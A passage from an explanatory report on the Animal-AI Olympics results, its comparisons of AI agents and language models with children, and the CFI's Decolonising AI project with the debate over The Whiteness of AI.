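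Makoviichuk designed the training arenas by hand and randomised some of their details. After a round of training, Makoviichuk studied the agent's behaviour on a separate set of home-made tests, then adjusted the algorithm, arenas or rewards to correct its faults. One adjustment was a small reward for moving upwards, which made the agent seek out ramps. The agent trained for 70 million steps, according to *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023). The runner-up, ironbar, also used a customised form of PPO, trained for 20 million steps and won the prize for biological plausibility.

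### Results by category

Crosby and colleagues sorted the 900 tests into twelve categories. The means below cover only the entries that beat the baseline overall.

| Category | What the agent has to do | Baseline (% passed) | Mean entry (%) | Best entry (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | Cope with each kind of object separately | 56.7 | 61.0 | 75.6 |
| Y-mazes | Choose between two visible options | 72.5 | 76.3 | 88.4 |
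| Detours | Go round a barrier to reach food | 0.0 | 17.5 | 31.1 |
| Radial mazes | Collect food from several arms without revisiting them | 7.4 | 30.5 | 51.9 |
| Spatial elimination | Work out where hidden food must be | 0.0 | 14.3 | 25.9 |
| Delayed gratification | Wait for a larger reward | 32.1 | 29.0 | 50.0 |
| Support and gravity | Get food that is falling or resting on something | 40.7 | 30.6 | 44.4 |
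| Object permanence | Find food that has moved out of sight | 0.0 | 8.0 | 25.6 |
| Numerosity | Choose the side with more food | 41.1 | 40.7 | 50.0 |
| Tool use | Use movable objects to get food | 0.8 | 3.4 | 9.5 |
| Generalisation | Handle new colours and odd layouts | 26.7 | 35.0 | 54.4 |
| Internal models | Keep going when the lights go out | 28.9 | 40.5 | 57.8 |

The highest score was 88.4%, on Y-mazes, but a baseline agent that only follows colours passed 72.5% of the same tests. The entries made more meaningful progress on detours, spatial elimination and object permanence, where the baseline failed every test. Even so, the best agents reliably solved all three variants of a task only in the introductory tests and some of the mazes. Almost none of the agents could use tools.

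On support and gravity, the trained agents did worse on average than the baseline. The organisers watched them and found that many ignored food in the upper half of the picture. The agents had probably trained mostly with food on the ground and learned to approach coloured balls only when they were low in the picture. The baseline adds up pixels at every height, so it responds to food on a ledge as strongly as to food on the ground.

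The mean entry also fell slightly below the baseline on delayed gratification and numerosity. In the numerosity tests, an agent can choose correctly without any sense of number, because the side with more food will often have more food-coloured pixels. A pass rate of around 40% is therefore not evidence that an agent can count.

### The comparison with children

GoodAI had advertised the competition as a way to measure AI agents against several animal species. Beyret and colleagues wrote that nematode worms could solve some of the easier tests and that only animals such as crows and chimpanzees had solved the hardest. Those animals had been tested on real apparatus, though, not in the simulated arena. Beyret and colleagues also put human performance at close to 100%.

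The first direct comparison was with children. In *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (2022), Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues turned 40 of the tests into an online game, four from each of ten difficulty levels. They recruited families through social media, showed the children a two-minute video and gave them some practice rounds. After excluding any child or agent that failed more than two of the four easiest tests, they analysed the results of 52 children aged 6 to 10 and 30 competition entries.

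Accuracy was the share of available points earned, not the share of tests passed. The children averaged 0.61 and the agents 0.34. The two groups did not differ significantly on the first two levels, which involve simple food-finding and choices between visible rewards, but the children did significantly better on all the others. The two best agents, ironbar and Trrrrr, each ranked at about the 22nd percentile of the children.

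The children had twice as long as the agents for each test. In a pilot, five adults had failed several tests under the agents' time limits because they were still learning the controls. The extra time probably widened the gap, most of all on long tests, but it is unlikely to account for all of it. On one detour test, both top agents drove into a transparent barrier and kept pushing, so more time would not have helped. The children could also learn from one test to the next, while the agents had the advantage of receiving their exact speed as data. Since the children played at home, nobody could check whether a parent was helping.

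The children's results do not support the claim that people find these tests easy. Their average score was below the average pass mark, and they struggled with tool use, although each of the 40 tests was solved by at least six children. Age made no significant difference, but experience with joystick games seemed to matter, so the scores partly reflect skill at video games.

Results on individual tests are more informative than the averages about what the agents had learned. Trrrrr passed a test with a Y-shaped fence when the food was inside the Y, but failed when the agent and the food swapped places. In one test of delayed gratification, ironbar waited for the better reward and Trrrrr did not. In another, with the lights going on and off, Trrrrr waited and ironbar did not. An agent that had learned to wait for a better reward should have passed both.

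Makoviichuk's reward for upward movement also had mixed effects. On two tests with ramps, ironbar succeeded and Trrrrr failed, even though only Trrrrr had this incentive. In a third test, Trrrrr circled on a large ramp while the food lay in a hole. The reward had taught the agent to favor ramps without teaching it when to use them.

### Later learning agents

Voudouris, Slater and colleagues later tried Dreamer-v3, a reinforcement learning system that learns to predict the consequences of its actions and had achieved leading results in the video game Minecraft. They trained it on one variant of each of the 300 tasks, an advantage the 2019 entrants did not have, and then ran it on all 900 tests. It would still have come 25th in a field of 64. A hand-coded agent that headed for food would have come 27th, and one that moved at random would have come 60th. An ordinary version of PPO, with the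 same training as Dreamer-v3, would have come 61st.

Makoviichuk won with PPO too, so the choice of algorithm cannot explain the result. The winning agent had a customised network, sharper images, almost three times as many training steps and purpose-built arenas, and nobody has established which of these mattered most. Beyret and colleagues had foreseen this difficulty in 2019. A competition that lets entrants choose their own training compares combinations of algorithm and training, so it cannot show which algorithm is better.

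Researchers can now add buttons and food dispensers to the platform, and the agent can take the form of a hedgehog, a panda or a pig to appeal to children. There are now more than 12,000 tests of object permanence alone.

### Language models in the arena

In *A Little Less Conversation, a Little More Action, Please* (2024), Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues gave the children's 40 tests to three general-purpose AI models: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. None had any special training for the arena. The researchers explained the rules and objects in writing. Each model received a still picture and wrote a short script using three commands: "Go" moved the agent a number of steps, "Turn" rotated it by a number of degrees, and "Think" let the model reason in words. After the arena carried out the script, the model received one new picture.

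The models passed some tests on the first two levels and very few after that. They did not beat the ten best competition entries on any level, and the children outperformed them throughout. In a second experiment, covering the first three levels, the researchers added a worked example with pictures. GPT-4o improved on two levels, but overall the example made little difference.

These scores probably understate what the models could do. The children and the 2019 agents could adjust their movements continuously, whereas a model saw nothing while its script ran. If it turned all the way round, it could miss food to one side. The models often lined up almost correctly with a ball and then went just past it. This was more likely because the researchers had told them not to turn by less than 25 degrees, so a small correction took two larger turns in opposite directions. To save money, the researchers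 also allowed only 30 scripts per test, which penalised the models most in tests with a lot of food to collect.

Animal researchers have made the same kind of mistake. In early experiments, dogs seemed unable to keep track of hidden objects. The experimenter hid a reward in a container, moved the container, left the reward in a new place and showed the dog that the container was empty. The dogs often failed to find the reward. Later work showed that the container had distracted them, and other tests suggest that dogs understand that hidden objects still exist. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz use this case to warn that a failure may come from the way researchers present a task. Mecattaf and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty with steering may have hidden the models' reasoning on some tests, and propose training models on simple navigation first.

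### What the old scores say about current models

There appear to be no published results on the testbed for models released in 2025 or 2026. The figures above therefore show how AI agents performed in 2019 and general-purpose models in 2024, and AI has changed a great deal since then.

ARC-AGI-3 is another test of unfamiliar interactive tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that when it launched the test in March 2026, people could solve all of the environments, while the leading models scored under 1%. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 79% on the standard set-up, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on that set-up and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

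A high score on ARC-AGI-3 does not guarantee a high score in the arena, because ARC-AGI-3 does not require a model to steer a body among rolling balls and ramps. A new trial would also need new tests, because the organisers published all 900 of the original tests after the competition and a current model may have been trained on them.

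## The Decolonising AI project

Decolonising AI was a CFI project on how inequalities and ideas inherited from colonialism shape AI and the way people imagine it. Kanta Dihal, who studies stories about science and co-wrote the Nuffield roadmap, led the project. While the Animal-AI Olympics researchers wanted a fair way to measure intelligence, members of this project studied how people had used the idea of intelligence, including its role in empire, slavery and eugenics.

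CFI's page for the project describes the vicious cycle shown in its 2018 diagram, in which biased data and a lack of diversity among developers deepen existing injustices. It adds that developers from a narrow range of backgrounds build their own groups' values and interests into AI and leave out other people's. The page gives the example of Google's photo software, which labelled some Black people as gorillas. Google removed the "gorilla" label, which ended the insult but did not make the software better at recognising Black people. The project was meant to document how these causes reinforce each other, so that people could choose the most effective remedies. The Nuffield roadmap had called for similar evidence on marginalised groups.

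CFI had announced the project by October 2018, though its undated page *AI narratives and justice* still describes it as "in development". The project had a Race and Technology Reading Group, but its page lists no dated talks or events for 2019. The best evidence of work that year comes from two papers published in 2020. Stephen Cave consulted web sources for the first in October and November 2019, and he and Dihal were gathering figures for the second by the end of December.

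### What "decolonising" means

Cave and Dihal, in *The Whiteness of AI* (2020), describe decolonising AI as breaking down "the systems of oppression that arose with colonialism", which they say AI threatens to prolong. This meaning is broader than the end of rule by a colonial government. Mohamed, Png and Isaac, in *Decolonial AI* (2020), explain it through "coloniality", the patterns of power that outlasted colonial rule, such as racial hierarchies and assumptions about whose knowledge counts. Some scholars reject the broader meaning, including Eve Tuck and K. Wayne Yang, who argued in 2012 that decolonisation means giving Indigenous people back their land and is not a metaphor for other reforms.

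Decolonising AI in the broader sense goes further than removing bias from a dataset. Suppose a police force's face recognition system often fails on Black faces because its developers trained it mostly on photographs of White people. The usual remedy is to add photographs of Black people until the error rates are equal. In *Decolonising Computing*, a talk for the Open University, Mustafa Ali warns that this can harm the people it is supposed to help. If the police use the system mainly in Black neighbourhoods, a more accurate system lets them watch those neighbourhoods more closely. Accuracy still matters, since a false match can lead to a wrongful arrest. But Ali also wants people to ask who will be watched, who made that decision, and whether anyone should build the system at all.

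### What intelligence tests were for

*The Problem with Intelligence* (Cave, 2020) traces the link between intellect and power to Aristotle, who argued that people with more reason should rule those with less, and that anyone who lacks it is a slave by nature. For most of the next two thousand years, Europeans justified power by divine or inherited right. Aristotle's argument became useful again in the seventeenth century, when European states were conquering and enslaving other peoples. Europeans took their superior technology as proof that they were more intelligent and therefore entitled to rule.

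Scientists then tried to measure the supposed difference. They began with skull size, but by the mid-nineteenth century the evidence had proved them wrong. In *Hereditary Genius* (1869) the English scientist Francis Galton argued that mental ability is inherited and determines success in life. He also coined the word "eugenics" for improving human stock through breeding. Eugenicists later relied on intelligence tests to decide who was fit to have children.

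Alfred Binet designed the first modern intelligence test in France in 1905 to find children who needed special education. American psychologists in the eugenics movement turned it into a scale for ranking everyone. One of them, Lewis Terman, published a revised version in 1916 and predicted that testing would reveal "enormously significant racial differences". During the First World War, the psychologists tested 1.75 million people for the US Army. Carl Brigham used the results in 1923 to rank "Nordic" people as the most intelligent and Black Americans as the least, and later created the SAT, the American college entrance test. Brigham eventually admitted that his analysis of inherited racial difference was baseless, but by then it had contributed to much stricter immigration laws.

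This history is well documented. Cave argues that the word "intelligence" still carries a judgement about who deserves power. He does not claim that the history discredits intelligence testing as a whole, and he takes no position on the science of general intelligence. He suggests five ways this judgement may affect AI, some with much more support than others.

| Suggested effect | Support that Cave offers |
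|---|---|
| People overrate intelligence and credit it with everything civilisation has achieved. | Stephen Hawking and three other scientists wrote this in 2014, and some 8,000 people signed an open letter that repeated it. |
| Admiration for brilliance keeps some groups out of the field. | In a US study, disciplines that prized brilliance had fewer women and African Americans. |
| People expect AI to master nature and so solve problems like climate change. | Demis Hassabis, the founder of DeepMind, has spoken of AI in this way. |
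| Worry about jobs centres on professionals, although marginalised people are more at risk. | Books and headlines ask what will happen to lawyers. |
| Elites fear superintelligence because they have used intelligence to justify their own power. | Kate Crawford observed that the loudest voices on the subject were affluent white men. |

The second suggestion has the best evidence, although the study shows only a correlation, and other differences between disciplines could contribute to it. The fifth is a conjecture about motives. Cave could be right about why some people fear superintelligence whether or not the fear is justified.

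### Four kinds of White machine

*The Whiteness of AI* appeared in August 2020. Cave and Dihal write "White" for the ethnicity and "white" for the colour, and argue that AI is usually both. They first show that people can see a machine as having a race. In one experiment, researchers coloured pictures of a small humanoid robot, Nao, to match the skin of Black or White people. Between 53% and 70% of participants gave the robot the race that matched its colour, while 7% to 20% answered that race did not apply. In a video game, people also showed much the same bias towards shooting Black robots as towards shooting Black men. Another team compared online comments about three lifelike female robots and found over twice as many dehumanising comments about the Black and East Asian ones as about the White one.

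Cave and Dihal then looked at four kinds of AI:

- **Humanoid robots.** Many research robots are white plastic, and the most famous humanoid, Sophia, has a White woman's face.
- **Voice assistants.** They usually speak standard White middle-class English. A former Apple employee recalled asking about African American English for Siri and hearing that Apple's products were for "the premium market".
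- **Stock images.** The authors searched Google Images on 13 April 2020 through an anonymous browser. Many results for "artificial intelligence" were brains and circuits, but the human hands were White and the robots white. A search for "artificial intelligence robot" gave a stronger pattern.
- **Film and television.** White actors play the Terminator, the androids of *Blade Runner* and Ava in *Ex Machina*, and also voice the computers in *2001* and *Her*. The authors name *Westworld* and *Humans* as recent exceptions.

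The simplest explanation for why AI is portrayed as White is that White designers treat Whiteness as the norm and reproduce it without thinking. Cave and Dihal find this insufficient, because the same film industry has often given aliens other races. For example, Ming the Merciless in *Flash Gordon* is an East Asian stereotype, and critics saw Jar Jar Binks in *Star Wars* as a West Indian one. They therefore propose that White culture associates intelligence, professional work and power with White people, and so imagines a machine with these qualities as White. This would explain why the rebels in *Blade Runner* are White even though the story resembles a slave revolt. They also suggest that White robot servants let people imagine a life of ease without the women of colour who now do much of the housework.

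The comparison with aliens is good evidence that habit cannot be the full explanation, but it does not show which of the other explanations is right. The idea about servants is especially hard to test. An advertisement in which a white robot serves a White family is consistent with that idea, but equally consistent with habit.

Cave and Dihal describe three possible harms. Portraying AI as White may discourage people of colour from working in the field and influence who gets hired. They speculate that people may defer more readily to a machine they see as White when it makes decisions about someone who is not. Public concern may also focus on White middle-class men. They say that all of this needs further investigation. In the University of Cambridge's press release, Dihal predicted that people of colour would find it harder to build careers in AI because it seems White, whereas the paper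 says only that this could happen.

### Thirty-nine pictures

*The White of the AI* (2021), an article in the magazine Quillette, attacked the paper's evidence. It counted only 39 images in the paper and found that the 18 in the robot search showed fewer than ten different robots. It argued that plastic is naturally white, so a white robot has no more to do with race than a white fridge. It complained that the paper left out counterexamples such as Kyoko, the Japanese robot in *Ex Machina*, and the lifelike robots that Hiroshi Ishiguro builds in his own image. It also pointed to the many people from India and China who work in AI.

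Cave and Dihal limit their claim to the English-speaking West, so the objections about Japanese robots and Chinese employment figures do not refute it. The Nao experiment also shows that many people do read race into a robot's colour. But the criticism of the sample is fair, because two searches on one day cannot establish how common an image is. One of the paper's own sources also fits the argument poorly. It says that the vast majority of lifelike robots have "Asian or Caucasian" features, which suggests a lack of Black and Hispanic robots more than uniform Whiteness.

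*Artificial Intelligence Is Stereotypically Linked More with Socially Dominant Groups* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) used language models trained on large collections of English text to measure how closely words are associated. Words for AI were closer to words for White people than to words for non-White people by 0.36 standard deviations, a larger gap than those for wealth (0.27), gender (0.25) and age (0.15). A test of 97 people in China found the same preferences. These results support the basic observation with far more data than 39 pictures, though part of the analysis counted Irish people as non-White. As the researchers point out, the results do not show what causes the association.

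### Testing the predicted harms

No experiment seems to have tested the first harm, that White portrayals of AI keep people out of the field, so it remains a plausible guess. A researcher could test it by randomly assigning students to see different images of AI and then offering them a place on a course.

In *Computational Cognitive Modeling to understand the effects of Racializing AI*, Dulam and Dancy (2025) come closer to testing the second. They recruited 1,008 people in the United States to play a simple computer game with an AI partner. In each round, players could help the partner trap a pig for 25 points or leave through an exit for 5, and they lost a point for every move. They told some players that the AI had learned by watching Black people and others that it had learned by watching White people, sometimes with a photograph. A control group heard nothing about race. Every player's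 partner was actually the same path-finding program.

Among the 935 players analysed, the story about the AI's training had no significant effect on scores overall (p = 0.12), but its effect differed between racial groups. Players who identified as Asian, mixed or other were least likely to say that the AI had cooperated when they thought it had learned from Black people. White players said so slightly more often about the "Black" AI than the "White" one. The players had to guess whether their partner would help them, which is different from deciding whether to trust a computer's verdict on a job applicant.

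The third harm concerns whose problems get attention. Wang, Xia and colleagues asked GPT-4o which occupations AI would benefit and which it would replace. Across 65 occupations, prestige correlated strongly with benefit (r = 0.71), while the model tended to link cleaners, cooks and drivers with replacement. This does not fit well with the idea that people see AI mainly as a threat to professionals. But a model's associations are a poor measure of how many newspaper articles or policies deal with each group.

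### Would more varied machines help?

Making more machines that look or sound like people of other races may not solve the problem of White images. Park (2021) replied to Cave and Dihal in *More than Skin Deep* that a White way of framing the world goes beyond casting, so more inclusive hiring cannot undo it. Cave and Dihal developed the point in *Race and AI* (2021). A White character can be a hero, a villain or a fool without representing all White people, whereas a character of colour usually stands for a whole group and gets a narrower range of roles. A film could include robots of several races and still repeat old stereotypes. Giving a robot servant dark skin might be worse than leaving it white. According to *Stereotypical nationality representations in HRI*, one proposal is to make robots blue or green.

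AI companions have made this a practical problem. In 2023 Meta introduced Liv, an AI profile of a "proud Black queer momma of two" who talked about fried chicken and collard greens. The company removed it in 2025 after critics called it a caricature. In *Stereotypically Yours*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) had three language models play companions of different races and answer questionnaires designed for people. In all three models, the Asian male companions were more submissive than the White male ones, although the instructions mentioned race but no stereotypes. The team also interviewed 12 users of AI companions, some of whom disliked obvious racial signals but still expected answers that reflected a distinct culture. Just leaving race out would not satisfy them.

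### From pictures to power

Mohamed, Png and Isaac published *Decolonial AI* in the same journal and year as *The Whiteness of AI*, but focus more on institutions and labour. They discuss the "ghost workers" who label AI training data, often in former colonies and for very low pay, though they accept that the work brings income and flexibility. They also object to companies testing products where the law is weak. Cambridge Analytica, for instance, tried out its tools in elections in Nigeria and Kenya, partly because data protection there was weaker than in Britain. The Nuffield roadmap doubted many claims about the firm's abilities, but the objection holds even if the tools did not work, because the firm exposed Nigerians and Kenyans to risks that British law would have limited.

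This approach leads to more concrete remedies. A labour law, for example, might raise a data worker's wages, which new stock photographs will not do. Mohamed and colleagues want developers to question their own assumptions as they work, to learn from the people their systems affect, and to support groups such as Black in AI and the Deep Learning Indaba, through which communities can shape the technology. They warn that decolonial theory can reduce the world to "the West and the rest". Two of the three worked at DeepMind, and they say themselves that large technology companies resemble the old imperial centres.

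Ali goes further and doubts that computing can be decolonised at all. Charles Babbage designed his calculating engines at the height of the British Empire, Alan Turing broke codes in a world war, and the internet began as a Cold War project. If computing has been used for conquest and control from the start, a fairer version may only extend that use. The best reply is that a tool's origin does not determine its use. Mohamed and colleagues cite researchers who used machine learning to look for racial disparities in medical care, which could help doctors correct them. Ali allows for such work, since he asks designers to build systems with and for people on the margins. His doubt is more persuasive when applied to particular systems, such as face recognition for the police, which it may be best not to build.

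### AI stories and the debate since

Dihal also led Global AI Narratives, which studies how people in different regions imagine AI. It was more a sister project than a result of Decolonising AI, since it already had funding from DeepMind and the Templeton World Charity Foundation while Decolonising AI was in development. It addressed a gap in *The Whiteness of AI*, whose examples come almost entirely from the English-speaking West. In an interview for the podcast *The Good Robot*, Dihal discussed the need for many local stories about AI and recommended science fiction from other parts of the world. Dihal and Cave edited a book on the subject, *Imagining AI*, which Desirable Digitalisation dates to 2023. Cave leads that later programme, on just and sustainable AI, with Markus Gabriel of the University of Bonn. CFI now lists Dihal as a visitor and associate fellow.

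Scholars still cite *The Whiteness of AI*, but much of the decolonial debate is now about who owns the technology. In *Decolonising AI*, Eke and Reyes Cruz object that companies and experts from richer countries dominate the design of AI and the discussion of its ethics. Akhil Bhardwaj of the University of Bath, quoted in the University of Colorado Boulder's *Conversations around the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), calls it "digital colonialism" when mostly Western companies take people's data without consent.

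Responsible AI UK (2025) reported that some African customers appeared to prefer language models from outside Africa, while others wanted local ones and rejected Western technology as neocolonial. The choice often depends on cost. Small African businesses choose free or cheap models and rent computing from cloud systems, mostly from other continents, because local storage is very expensive or does not exist.
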